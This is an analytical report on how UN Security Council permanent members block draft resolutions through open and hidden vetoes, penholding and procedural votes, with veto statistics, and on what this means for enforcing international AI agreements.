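# Hidden vetoes in the UN Security Council: how draft resolutions are blocked before a vote, and what this means for enforcing AI agreements

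## The veto, and the blocking that leaves no record

The United Nations (UN) Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states sit, elects the other ten (the E10) for two-year terms. Any permanent member can defeat a Council decision on a matter of substance by voting against it. This power is called the veto, although the word does not appear in the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty.

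Permanent members also block decisions without voting. A member that lets others know it would vote against a draft can often keep it from reaching a vote, or get it rewritten first. Diplomats and researchers call this a hidden veto, or pocket veto. It leaves little official trace, and published veto tallies omit it.

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the veto at the Yalta Conference in February 1945. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council's work, explains that the veto was meant to keep the major powers invested in the UN. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had faltered without the United States. States also accepted that the major powers should be able to block enforcement measures that might involve their own armed forces. Smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference, where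 governments negotiated the Charter. Tom Connally, a US senator, told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up a copy to make the point. Abolishing the veto now would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

### The voting rule

Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Some early legal commentators read this literally, as requiring all five to vote yes. The Council soon came to accept that an abstention does not block a decision. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain, after noting that a negative vote would have made adoption impossible, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. The International Court of Justice endorsed this practice in 1971. A permanent member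 that dislikes a text but can accept it therefore abstains.

The Council can even adopt a resolution that no permanent member votes for. It did so in December 1973, on a proposed Middle East conference, when four permanent members abstained and China did not take part (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*). This was impossible before 1965, because only six of the Council's eleven members were elected and a decision needed seven votes. Today the ten elected members can supply the required nine votes by themselves, provided that no permanent member votes no.

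A draft can thus fail because a permanent member vetoes it or because it wins fewer than nine votes, and both happened on 30 October 2026. The Council had to decide the future of its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory mostly under Moroccan control where the Polisario Front seeks independence. A US draft that would have ended the mission in 2027 and endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then won three votes, with the United States against and 11 members abstaining, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Lederer (2026) explained in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the United States did not have to use its veto because the Russian draft had fallen short of nine votes.

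The American "no" does not count as a veto because, by the definition in Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a negative vote is a veto only if it defeats a draft that has at least nine votes in favour. A permanent member can therefore block a draft without casting a veto if it persuades enough others to abstain that seven of the fifteen members withhold their support.

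Article 27(3) also requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter. Members often complied in the early years but have hardly ever done so since 1960. When Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway objected that a party to the dispute should have abstained. The abstention rule has never applied to Chapter VII, which covers coercive measures such as sanctions and the use of force, so a member may vote on those measures even when it is party to the dispute.

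### Procedural decisions

Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them. They include adopting the agenda of a meeting, suspending a meeting, inviting people to brief the Council and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, count 32 procedural votes at formal meetings, 19 of them on adopting the agenda. Permanent members sometimes lose these votes. Every year from 2014 to 2017, China objected to a meeting on human rights in North Korea, and each time the meeting went ahead. On 31 January 2022, Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops on the Ukrainian border and lost by ten votes to two, with three abstentions. But in 2018, a proposed briefing on human rights in Syria, which China and Russia opposed, got only eight votes and did not take place as a formal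 meeting.

Members can also disagree about whether a matter is procedural at all, and the veto applies to any vote on that question. A Polish delegate said at an early meeting that "whether the matter is procedural or not is not a procedural matter" (quoted on The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website that accompanies Sievers and Daws's book). A permanent member could therefore veto the proposal to treat a draft as procedural and then veto the draft itself, which diplomats call the double veto. The double veto is now mostly theoretical. *Eight points on 'preliminary question' or 'double veto'* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) notes that since 1959 members have implicitly agreed, at every vote on a resolution, whether the matter was procedural, and that the double veto has never applied to the adoption of an agenda.

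So nine members can hold a public discussion over a permanent member's objection, but they cannot adopt a substantive decision if that member votes no.

### Resolutions and statements

The Council votes on resolutions, which it uses to set up peacekeeping missions, impose sanctions and authorise force. A presidential statement is also a formal decision, but the Council adopts it without a vote and all fifteen members have to agree to it. The Council's president, a role that rotates monthly among the members, usually reads the statement out at a public meeting. A press statement also needs the agreement of all fifteen members, but it is not a decision, and the UN issues it with a notice that it is "not an official record".

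Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, argue that a decision's legal force depends on its content, not its format, although many people assume that only resolutions can bind states. In January 2015, for instance, the Council used a presidential statement to demand that the armed group Boko Haram disarm and release its captives. Members still put most mandatory provisions into resolutions, because governments widely regard resolutions as weightier.

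Where a text needs consensus, any of the fifteen members, elected or permanent, can stop it by withholding agreement. Such an objection does not count as a veto, but it often changes the form of what the Council publishes. Members tend to choose a press statement for a complex political message when they cannot agree on anything more formal, or expect that they will not, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012). The Council's first pronouncement on women, peace and security, in March 2000, was planned as a presidential statement, but some members opposed this, and the Council's president read the text to the press instead. An outsider who finds a press statement where a resolution seemed likely has some reason to suspect an objection, but the document does not show who objected or how firmly.

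### What counts as a hidden veto

In *Living with the Veto*, Security Council Report uses the terms "hidden" and "pocket" veto for drafts that never reach a formal vote, or reach one only after significant changes, because one or more permanent members explicitly or implicitly threatened a veto. The organisation's 2019 handbook used a narrower definition, which covered only drafts that sponsors did not formally table. The wider definition also includes resolutions that the Council adopted, sometimes unanimously.

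Céline Nahory of the Global Policy Forum, a non-governmental organisation, gave an early account of the practice in *The Hidden Veto* (2004). Nahory described it as "the quiet threat of possible veto use", which permanent members make mainly in the Council's closed consultations. Nahory also observed that elected members learn early in their terms which subjects will get them nowhere and stop raising them, so no threat is needed. The essay argues for abolishing the veto and gives no source for many of the threats it describes, so it is better evidence that observers recognised the practice in 2004 than of how common it was.

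A decision on what goes onto the agenda is legally procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it, as the votes on North Korea and Ukraine show. Nahory's essay needs correcting on this point, because it has permanent members insisting that such decisions are substantive and therefore open to a veto. A permanent member can still resist an item when the members negotiate the month's programme of work, and count on the others not to force a vote. This influence may be very effective, but nine members can override it.

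Hidden vetoes are hard to document because closed consultations have no formal record. A draft enters the UN's document system only if its sponsors circulate it as a Council document, which they usually do only when they expect the Council to adopt it. Earlier versions pass between diplomats by email. Security Council Report adds that people who took part in the same exchange may disagree about whether anyone implied a veto, and the permanent member concerned may deny it.

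Better records would only partly solve the problem of identifying hidden vetoes, because sponsors also drop drafts when they cannot find nine votes, and soften them to win over elected members or the country concerned. Calling the result a hidden veto means claiming that the draft would have passed, or passed in a stronger form, if the permanent member had not had a veto. Sometimes the evidence for this is good, but often a veto threat is one of several reasons, and it's not clear how much weight to give it.

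### Four outcomes

A 2022 General Assembly resolution requires the Assembly to hold a public debate on the matter whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency special session on it. A hidden veto does not trigger this requirement. On 17 September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a US draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on Iran. The draft had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The Assembly met two weeks later to examine the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). If the United States had dropped the draft in August, the 2022 resolution would not have required a meeting.

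A proposal that a permanent member opposes can end in any of the following ways.

| Outcome | Example | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|---|
| No draft is written | Chechnya, which Nahory lists among the conflicts that the Council ignored because a permanent member considered them its own affair | Usually nothing |
| A draft is written and shelved | The 2003 draft to authorise war against Iraq, which its sponsors dropped after France publicly threatened a veto | The draft, if its sponsors circulated it officially; press reports |
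| A draft is weakened and adopted | Resolution 1539 (2004) on children in armed conflict, weakened, by Nahory's account, after British and Russian objections | The final text and the vote; sometimes a leaked earlier version |
| A draft is voted on and vetoed | The 2026 draft on the Iran sanctions experts | The draft, the vote and the speeches |

Only the last of these is included in the veto count, which stood at 320 at the end of 2025. The other three are hidden vetoes if the threat or expectation of a veto caused them.

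France made its threat to veto the Iraq draft in public, which is unusual, but the draft might well have failed without a French veto because its sponsors (Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States) had also struggled to find nine votes. By contrast, the vote on Resolution 1539 shows no sign of the dispute that preceded it, because the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

The outcomes can also overlap. Sponsors may weaken a draft for weeks to avoid a veto and have it vetoed anyway, and a count of vetoes leaves out those concessions. Other sponsors want a veto, and put forward a draft they know will fail to show where they and their opponent stand. Security Council Report calls this "veto-baiting". The number of vetoes therefore depends partly on how often sponsors do this.

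### What an AI enforcement resolution would be

An AI enforcement resolution would be a Council decision that responds to a breach of an international agreement on AI, for example by ordering inspections or imposing sanctions. The Council is attractive for this because UN members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions, so its orders could bind states that had never joined the agreement. But the leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese companies, so the government answering for a breach may well hold a veto. If the draft came under Chapter VII, as sanctions normally would, the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain would not apply, and that government could vote on measures against itself. It could veto the draft in public and face a debate in the General Assembly, or make its position known early enough that no other member thinks a draft is worth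 writing.

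## How a draft resolution is written and negotiated

Council members settle most of a resolution's wording before they meet to vote on it. By custom, one member, known as the penholder, drafts the texts on a given subject and leads the negotiations on them. On most subjects the penholder is France, the United Kingdom or the United States (the P3). The penholder usually also requests meetings on the subject and speaks first in them.

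Council members don't have to follow a set procedure when they negotiate a resolution. Most resolutions renew a peacekeeping mission or a sanctions regime, and Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) sets out the steps a conscientious penholder might follow for such a renewal. The vote normally takes place about two or three weeks after all fifteen members first see a text.

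### From first text to vote

The penholder first decides whether to write anything, and a decision not to draft leaves no document behind. *Backgrounder on the "penholder" practice for drafting outcome documents* (Sievers and Daws, 2023) points out that the Council may fail to respond at all to a new development if the penholder chooses not to address it.

A penholder that goes ahead often consults the government concerned, the countries that supply troops, and the UN Secretariat (the organisation's staff). It also asks the other permanent members for their views, sometimes by sharing an early text called a pre-zero draft. According to The Global Observatory's *Sharing the Pen in the UN Security Council*, the text usually goes first to the rest of the P3 and close allies, then to Russia and China, and finally to the full Council. On African subjects, penholders now also approach the three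 African elected members early, because a text on Africa has little chance without their support.

At this stage, a permanent member can persuade the penholder to remove a provision by calling it unacceptable. The other members then receive a text without the provision and have no earlier version to compare it with. Hidden vetoes are probably hardest to detect here, since only a few diplomats know what the penholder removed.

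But a missing draft does not prove that a permanent member objected. The United Kingdom, the penholder on Somalia, apparently explored the idea of a Council text on what should follow the UN mission there, which was due to end in October 2026. According to Security Council Report, the idea failed largely because Somalia, then an elected member without a veto, was uncomfortable with it.

The penholder next emails a "zero draft" to all fifteen members. Their experts meet, usually at the penholder's offices, to read the text through and then negotiate it line by line. Any member can propose changes, and the penholder decides which to include. If the permanent members have already agreed on the text, the penholder may be reluctant to reopen it when an elected member asks for changes. These meetings have no official record. Each delegation has the successive drafts, but outsiders see them only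 if someone leaks them.

After one or more rounds, the penholder circulates a revised text under a silence procedure, under which it counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. If a member objects, or "breaks silence", the penholder usually talks to the objectors separately and revises the text again. A text with nine votes can pass over an elected member's objection, but not over that of a permanent member prepared to veto it. A permanent member's objection alone does not show that it would veto, because it may break silence over wording and later abstain. The exchange takes place mostly by email, so the public learns of it only through leaks, diplomats' remarks or reporting.

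When negotiations end, the sponsors put the draft "in blue", the form in which it goes to a vote. The name comes from the blue ink the Council began using for these drafts in the 1960s. Sievers and Daws (2023), in *With Albania as Chair, Informal Working Group on documentation and procedure agrees*, explain that sponsors put a draft in blue either because they have enough support or because they expect no further progress. A draft in blue may therefore be heading for adoption or for a veto. The vote usually follows within 24 hours, but sponsors occasionally change the text first, and a permanent member can still urge them not to call a vote.

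The full public record begins with the meeting at which the Council votes. It includes the final draft, each member's vote and the speeches, in which members may complain about the negotiations. It omits the texts that members rejected earlier.

### The power to draft and the power to veto

France, the United Kingdom and the United States have both the veto and the penholder's influence, so the two are easy to confuse. A penholder can set the starting text, choose the deadline or decline to draft at all. A member that wants to change the text has to persuade the penholder or threaten to withhold its vote.

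The deadline matters because experts need time to study a draft and get instructions from their capitals. Penholders say they accept this, but Security Council Report notes that they sometimes see a long timetable as a disadvantage, since it lets others raise contentious issues. When a mission's mandate is about to expire, a member that dislikes the draft also has to consider what would happen if the mission lapsed. The Council can give itself more time with a "technical rollover", a short extension that leaves the mandate unchanged. In March 2026 it used one to extend its political mission in Afghanistan for three months.

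A permanent member can signal a veto without being the penholder, the member that leads the drafting. China and Russia are penholders on few issues, but either can block any substantive draft. In August 2023, for example, Russia vetoed a draft resolution by France and the United Arab Emirates to renew sanctions on Mali, and the sanctions ended.

Russia could end the sanctions without a majority because they had an expiry date and it could veto their renewal. Sanctions with no expiry date stay in force until the Council passes a resolution to lift them, which any permanent member can veto. When a penholder chooses between a fixed term and an open-ended one, it therefore also decides whether the veto will later help members who want to end the sanctions or members who want to keep them.

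Blocking by the P3 may also be harder to detect than blocking by China or Russia. A P3 member that wants to spare an ally may only need to not draft a text on a subject where it holds the pen. China and Russia more often have to object to a text that another member has written, so at least one other government knows of the objection. It is not clear how often penholders decline to draft a text to protect an ally.

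### Who holds the pen

In May 2026 Security Council Report counted 45 active items on the Council's agenda and found that the P3 held or shared the pen on 34 of them. The share seems to have changed little since 2023, when the Global Observatory put the P3 in the lead, alone or jointly, on 33 of 45 subjects (26 of 33 country subjects and 7 of 12 thematic ones). The two counts may divide the agenda differently, so a difference of one means little.

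The P3's share of adopted resolutions is larger still. The following table groups the 44 resolutions of 2025 by penholder, using the lists in Security Council Report's annexes.

| Penholder | Resolutions in 2025 | Main subjects |
|---|---:|---|
| United Kingdom alone | 11 | Somalia, Libya, Yemen, Cyprus, Colombia |
| United States alone | 11 | South Sudan, Sudan, Gaza, Ukraine, Western Sahara |
| France alone | 6 | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lebanon |
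| France or the United States with an elected member | 7 | Haiti, Red Sea, ship inspections off Libya |
| United States with Russia | 2 | Golan Heights |
| Elected members only | 4 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, peacebuilding, youth, peaceful settlement of disputes |
| China with Denmark | 1 | Afghanistan |
| No penholder | 2 | Elections to the International Court of Justice |

The P3 wrote or co-wrote 37 of the 42 resolutions that had a penholder, or 88%. This is higher than their share of agenda items, probably because many of their subjects involve missions and sanctions that the Council has to renew regularly. Elected members wrote four resolutions without a permanent member, and only the one on Bosnia and Herzegovina concerned a particular country.

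These figures cover only adopted resolutions, so they leave out drafts that failed or that nobody circulated. They also do not show how much other members changed the penholder's text.

Russia also leads the drafting on less important subjects than the P3 do. SCProcedure's *2026 Security Council Penholders / Lead Countries* (2026) lists Russia as sole penholder only for a UN diplomatic centre in Central Asia, on which the Council has produced no text since 2018. Russia shares the pen with the United States on the Golan Heights and on Syria's political affairs. For Ukraine, the list names five European members "or" Russia, because both sides produce drafts. China is listed only for Afghanistan, and AI is not on the list as a subject.

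### How the practice arose

In the early 1990s the Council's president usually led the negotiations, with all members taking part. By the end of the decade, France, the United Kingdom and the United States often competed to circulate the first draft. Carne Ross, a British diplomat at the UN from 1997 to 2002, recalled that "getting the first draft out was very, very important", because its author would then chair the experts' talks. In 2001 France and the United Kingdom each drafted a resolution to overhaul the programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies. The British text, not the French one, became the basis for negotiation.

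From about 2003 the three governments divided the subjects among themselves. Sievers and Daws argue that they did so mainly to stop competing with each other, although the arrangement may now look like a plan to exclude everyone else. France and the United Kingdom tended to take subjects that concerned their former colonies, and the United States took those that mattered most to its foreign policy. The Council did not appoint these penholders and publishes no official list of them.

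Elected members accepted this division at first, but they objected more when a P3 member also claimed a new subject, as the United Kingdom did with Yemen in 2011. That year India's ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, complained in a Council debate that penholding had become "a monopoly of permanent members".

Elected members have sometimes been able to take the lead on new subjects, as Ireland did in 2021 on the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. *Lessons from E10 Engagement on the Security Council* (Boutellis, 2022), a study based partly on interviews with diplomats, reports that Ireland met resistance from the Council's African and Caribbean members, who did not regard Ethiopia as formally a Council matter. It also quotes Estonia's ambassador, who said that anybody can grab a pen, but other members have to accept the person holding it.

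### Attempts at reform

The Council records agreements about its working methods in presidential notes, which need the consent of all members. In a 2014 note, members supported the penholder arrangement "where appropriate", but also agreed that any member may be a penholder. They repeated both points in Note 507, a 2017 compendium of the Council's working methods. They added that members could serve as penholders jointly and that all members should be able to take part fully in preparing texts.

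As chairs of the Council's working group on procedure, Kuwait and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines tried to get more detailed guidelines adopted in 2018 and 2021, but could not reach consensus. Brazil and the United Arab Emirates tried again in 2023. The elected members agreed on a common draft, France wrote its own, and China merged the two.

In the resulting note, members agreed that each of them "should have the opportunity" to hold or share a pen, on both country and thematic subjects. Under the note, penholders should share drafts early and consult all members in good time. Where possible, they should allow at least 24 hours for a silence procedure and another 24 between putting a draft in blue and the vote. Members that do not hold the pen should give timely comments, preferably in writing.

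In December 2024 the Council incorporated these provisions into a revised Note 507. Members also encouraged penholders to hold at least one informal round of discussion with the whole Council on every draft except technical rollovers.

These commitments are weak. Phrases such as "whenever possible" let a penholder set a shorter deadline, and Sievers and Daws report that drafts often stay in blue only overnight instead of for 24 hours. A penholder can also circulate a draft early, as requested, after showing the permanent members an earlier text. In 2026, Security Council Report still described consultation with the permanent members as a normal step before the zero draft. Penholders do report on their conduct to the working group, but some have done little more than list the steps they took. The working group had stopped meeting by May 2026 because members could not agree on who would chair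 the Council's subsidiary bodies that year.

A stronger rule would need another presidential note, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States would have to agree to. They prefer to decide case by case whether to share the pen and with whom.

### The contest over Afghanistan

Afghanistan was one of the few country subjects that elected members had regularly led. Japan held the pen in 2024 and left the Council at the end of that year. China, Pakistan and South Korea all wanted to replace Japan, and China invited the other two to share the role. Pakistan agreed. South Korea asked for more time, and the United States, which did not want China to hold the pen, began discussing a partnership with South Korea.

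The UN mission in Afghanistan needed a new mandate by March 2025. In early February China and Pakistan circulated a draft to renew it, and South Korea and the United States circulated another the next day. Members then agreed that China would merge the two drafts, because it was Council president that month. Denmark, the president in March, joined China in leading the final talks, and the Council adopted the resolution on 17 March with all fifteen members as sponsors.

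This settled the text but not who would be penholder. The United States dropped its opposition later in the year, and China became sole penholder. Security Council Report, drawing on interviews with diplomats, suggests that one reason may have been China's behaviour over Haiti. In September 2025 the United States and Panama wanted the Council to authorise a larger force against Haitian gangs. China had doubts but abstained, and the resolution passed with 12 votes. If the diplomats are right, China became penholder partly because it did not veto the Haiti resolution, though the voting record shows only that it abstained.

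### The dispute over the P3's role

The P3 defend their position mainly by pointing to continuity and expertise. Resolutions on peacekeeping and sanctions have become long and technical, and elected members leave after two years. A penholder also needs specialists in New York and quick decisions from its capital. A 2021 workshop for incoming members recommended having 10 or 11 experts who work only on Council business, which is a lot for a small country. Some elected members accept part of this argument. *The penholder system and the rule of law in the Security Council* (Loiselle, 2019) cites Angola's 2015 comment that under the system, first drafts came from delegations that had known the subject for a long time, although Angola went on to ask for a larger role for elected members.

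However, continuity does not always require a permanent member. Between 2013 and 2023, successive groups of elected members held the pen on humanitarian aid to Syria, each handing the subject on to the next, even though the conflict was one of the most divisive on the Council's agenda.

France and the United Kingdom also say that they consult widely and look for compromise. In 2025 a British parliamentary committee likewise praised the UK's "strong and robust penholding process". Elected members often complain that drafts reach them late, that penholders resist their changes and that the P3 choose partners who already agree with them. In 2018 they asked the Council to consider letting the chair of a sanctions committee, always an elected member, automatically share the pen on the same subject if it wished. By May 2026 only Germany, Mexico and Sierra Leone had shared a pen while chairing the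 related committee.

The P3 have also turned down requests to share the pen. Boutellis reports that in 2019 France declined to share the pen on Mali with Germany and offered a related subject instead, which Germany refused. Even when a permanent member shares the pen, it may do most of the work and keep control of the text, leaving the elected member with a largely symbolic role. Not every elected member wants a pen. Some African members prefer to advise the penholder privately because a formal role would oblige them to compromise.

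China and Russia make many of the same complaints as the elected members. They accuse the P3 of setting artificial deadlines and failing to negotiate impartially, which they say has led to more abstentions and vetoes. The P3 attribute these to political disagreement and accuse Russia of obstructing texts that most members support. The Mali veto is an example. Russia objected to using sanctions to keep up outside pressure on Mali, whose government had rejected France as penholder six months earlier. France suggested that Russia wanted to end investigations of abuses in Mali, including those by the Wagner Group, a Russian military company.

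Security Council Report thinks the Council's divisions probably come more from clashing interests than from poor negotiating practice. That seems right for the hardest cases, since a longer deadline would not have reconciled France and Russia over Mali. But the choice of penholder can matter where the disagreement is narrower. From 2019 the Council failed to agree on a presidential statement about the UN's office in Central Africa, largely because of references to climate change. In 2024 the United Kingdom shared the pen with Mozambique, which reportedly helped win Russia's support, and the Council adopted a statement.

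China and Russia also have an interest in weakening the P3's position, and it is uncertain how they would behave if they held the pen on more issues. When China sought the pen on Afghanistan, it first invited two partners but ended up holding the pen alone.

### Limits on the penholder's control

No member needs the penholder's permission to submit a draft. The Council's rules of procedure allow several drafts on one subject, and members vote on them in the order of submission. Elected members have written their own drafts when the permanent members were deadlocked, as they did jointly with the Gaza ceasefire resolution of March 2024. A penholder's refusal to draft is therefore weaker than a veto, because another member can submit a draft and pass it with nine votes if no permanent member votes no.

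Russia has used rival drafts the most, first on Syria and more often since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It frequently puts them straight into blue without the usual negotiations, and most fail. On 11 March 2026 the Council adopted a resolution that Bahrain had submitted for a group of Arab states, condemning Iran's attacks on them. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. Russia's alternative, which called on all parties to stop fighting without naming any country, got four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

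A rival draft can still influence the text the Council adopts. In June 2011 the United States circulated a draft renewing the mandate of the UN force on the Golan Heights, which referred at length to the political situation in Syria. Russia answered with a draft in the technical language of earlier renewals. The two countries agreed to merge their texts, keeping references to events in the force's area but dropping those to demonstrations against the Syrian government. They have drafted the renewals together ever since.

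Elected members can also defeat a penholder's text if seven of them withhold their votes. According to Boutellis, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called the elected members the "sixth veto power". But they rarely all agree, and a permanent member can block a text with its own vote alone.

Procedural votes limit what a permanent member can block, as a dispute over Iran showed in March 2026. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 under a clause of the 2015 nuclear agreement. China and Russia consider the restoration invalid, so they deny that the committee overseeing the sanctions still exists. The United States, as Council president for March, wanted the committee to brief the Council.

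Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how China and Russia tried to prevent this. They objected to including the briefing in the month's programme of work, so the Council did not adopt a programme, and the United States circulated an informal plan instead. The United States also sent committee members a draft report, which would count as agreed if nobody objected by 9 March. China and Russia objected, so there was no report to present.

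The United States called the meeting anyway. On 12 March Russia asked for a procedural vote on whether to hold it. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the Council that it and China had been "compelled to block" the programme of work. Eleven members voted to go ahead, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The meeting took place because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. Russia's part in the earlier blocking is on the public record because the United States insisted on the meeting.

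The Council split the same way in September over the mandate of the sanctions experts, but that decision was substantive, so the two votes against were vetoes. Russia and China had strongly urged the United States not to call the vote, according to the Associated Press article *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had never started work. Guterres had proposed its members a year earlier, but they were never approved.

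## What the official count of vetoes shows

From 1946 through 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes, which blocked 264 draft resolutions and amendments. Security Council Report takes these totals from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), which lists the date, subject and vote for each blocked proposal. The table below groups that list by period.

| Period | Proposals blocked | Soviet Union / Russia | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Unattributed | All vetoes |
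|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1946–1989 | 193 | 114 | 67 | 30 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 233 |
| 1990–2014 | 30 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 36 |
| 2015–2024 | 37 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 47 |
| 2025 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 264 | 155 | 94 | 30 | 18 | 21 | 2 | 320 |

The two unattributed vetoes come from private votes on who should be UN Secretary-General.

At least five more vetoes followed in 2026. On 7 April China and Russia vetoed a draft by Bahrain on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping lane that Iran had effectively blockaded, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In September both vetoed the draft on the Iran sanctions experts, and in October Russia alone vetoed the draft on Western Sahara. These vetoes bring the total to at least 325 on 267 proposals.

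### Trends

Permanent members cast about five vetoes a year until 1989, between one and two a year from 1990 to 2014, and nearly five a year from 2015 to 2024. They blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. In 2024 they blocked seven, the most in any year since 1986.

The Soviet Union cast most of the early vetoes. The United States cast its first in March 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. Russia has used it most often since 2011, largely because of the war in Syria. China cast 16 vetoes between 2007 and 2025, all alongside Russia, but it often abstained on other drafts that Russia vetoed.

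Much of the recent rise in vetoes comes from a few conflicts. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 58 draft resolutions that permanent members vetoed between 2000 and September 2025. Nineteen were on the Middle East, including the Palestinian question, and 18 were on Syria, together nearly two-thirds of the total. Few vetoes in the whole record concern controlling a technology. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft that would have accepted a set of reports as the basis for international control of atomic energy, and in 2024 Russia vetoed a draft on weapons of mass destruction in outer space.

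### What the total includes

The total depends on whether one counts votes or blocked draft resolutions. On 31 October 1977, for example, France, the United Kingdom and the United States each voted against the same three drafts on South Africa, casting nine vetoes to block three drafts.

The count also depends on whether it includes amendments. In February 2025 Russia vetoed two amendments to a US draft on Ukraine, and the Council then adopted the draft without them. Including these amendments brings the total for 2025 to four vetoes, though neither of the two stopped a resolution. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, omits both and so has two vetoes for 2025. It also omits an amendment that the United States vetoed in December 2023.

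Sixty of the vetoes concerned applications to join the UN, and the Soviet Union cast 51 of these. On 13 December 1955 it vetoed 13 applicants, and the government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia. The Soviet Union vetoed some countries several times because they kept reapplying. Sievers and Daws argue that anyone who wants to know how often a member has blocked action on peace and security should exclude membership vetoes. Without them, Russia's total drops from 155 to 104 and the US total from 94 to 87, so the gap shrinks from 61 to 17.

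The Council votes in private on candidates for Secretary-General, and the official communiqués do not name the members that cast vetoes. The list includes one such veto from 1953, which the Soviet Union later acknowledged, and one from 1996, which the United States acknowledged. There were probably others. The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) cites the memoirs of Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, who wrote that the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment in 1950. It also mentions vetoes in 1961 and 1981. It leaves all of these out of its own total because their details are usually not public.

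Different counting rules can produce the same total by coincidence. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, also gives 320, because it includes the two Hormuz vetoes of that day but excludes the two private ones.

### Why one source has 199 vetoes and another 233

Nahory wrote in 2004 that permanent members cast 199 vetoes between 1946 and 1989, but the newer list has 233 for the same years. The counting rules explain most of the difference.

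Nahory probably counted blocked proposals rather than votes. According to a footnote to the essay, more than one permanent member cast 27 of the 216 vetoes up to April 2004. Only one member can cast a given vote, so "veto" here must mean a blocked proposal. The newer list also has 27 proposals that more than one member vetoed in that period. Thirteen of them drew three vetoes and 14 drew two, which is 40 votes more than one per proposal. Adding those 40 to the 193 proposals blocked by 1989 gives 233 votes.

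Nahory's count of 199 is still six higher than the 193 proposals on the newer list. Separate votes on paragraphs may explain the difference. In 1946, 1950 and 1972, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom vetoed seven individual paragraphs before vetoing the drafts that contained them, and the newer list mentions these only in footnotes. Adding the seven paragraphs to the 193 and removing the private vote of 1953 gives 199. But Nahory does not state any counting rules, so the match could be a coincidence.

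Nahory's essay gives the United States 60 vetoes and the Soviet Union 79 for 1946–1989, while the newer list has 67 and 114, and the difference remains unexplained. Security Council Report, a newer source, counts 96 Soviet vetoes in the Cold War, including 37 on membership, which does not match the list it cites for its totals. The list is the safer source because readers can check each entry against the meeting record.

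### Drafts that fail without a veto

On 30 December 2014 the Council voted on a Jordanian draft that set a one-year deadline for a peace agreement between Israel and the Palestinians and called for Israel to end its occupation by the end of 2017. Eight members voted for it, the United States and Australia voted against, and five abstained: Lithuania, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The draft fell one vote short of the nine it needed, so the American "no" was not a veto, and SCProcedure's list has no entry for that day. If any of the five had voted yes, the United States would have had to veto the draft to stop it.

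The voting record does not show whether the United States persuaded any of the five to abstain. Some may have disliked the text for their own reasons, in which case the draft would have failed even if no member had a veto. The failure would be a hidden veto only if at least one of them abstained because it expected the United States to block the draft anyway.

A permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the draft gets at least nine votes in favour, so a single vote can decide whether a failed draft enters the count. In February 2019 the Council voted on two drafts on Venezuela. The American draft got exactly nine votes, so the negative votes of China and Russia were vetoes. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the Russian draft, but it got only four votes, so theirs were not. If one supporter of the American draft had abstained, neither draft would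 have entered the count. On SCProcedure's list, seven of the 61 proposals blocked between 2000 and 2025 had exactly nine votes in favour.

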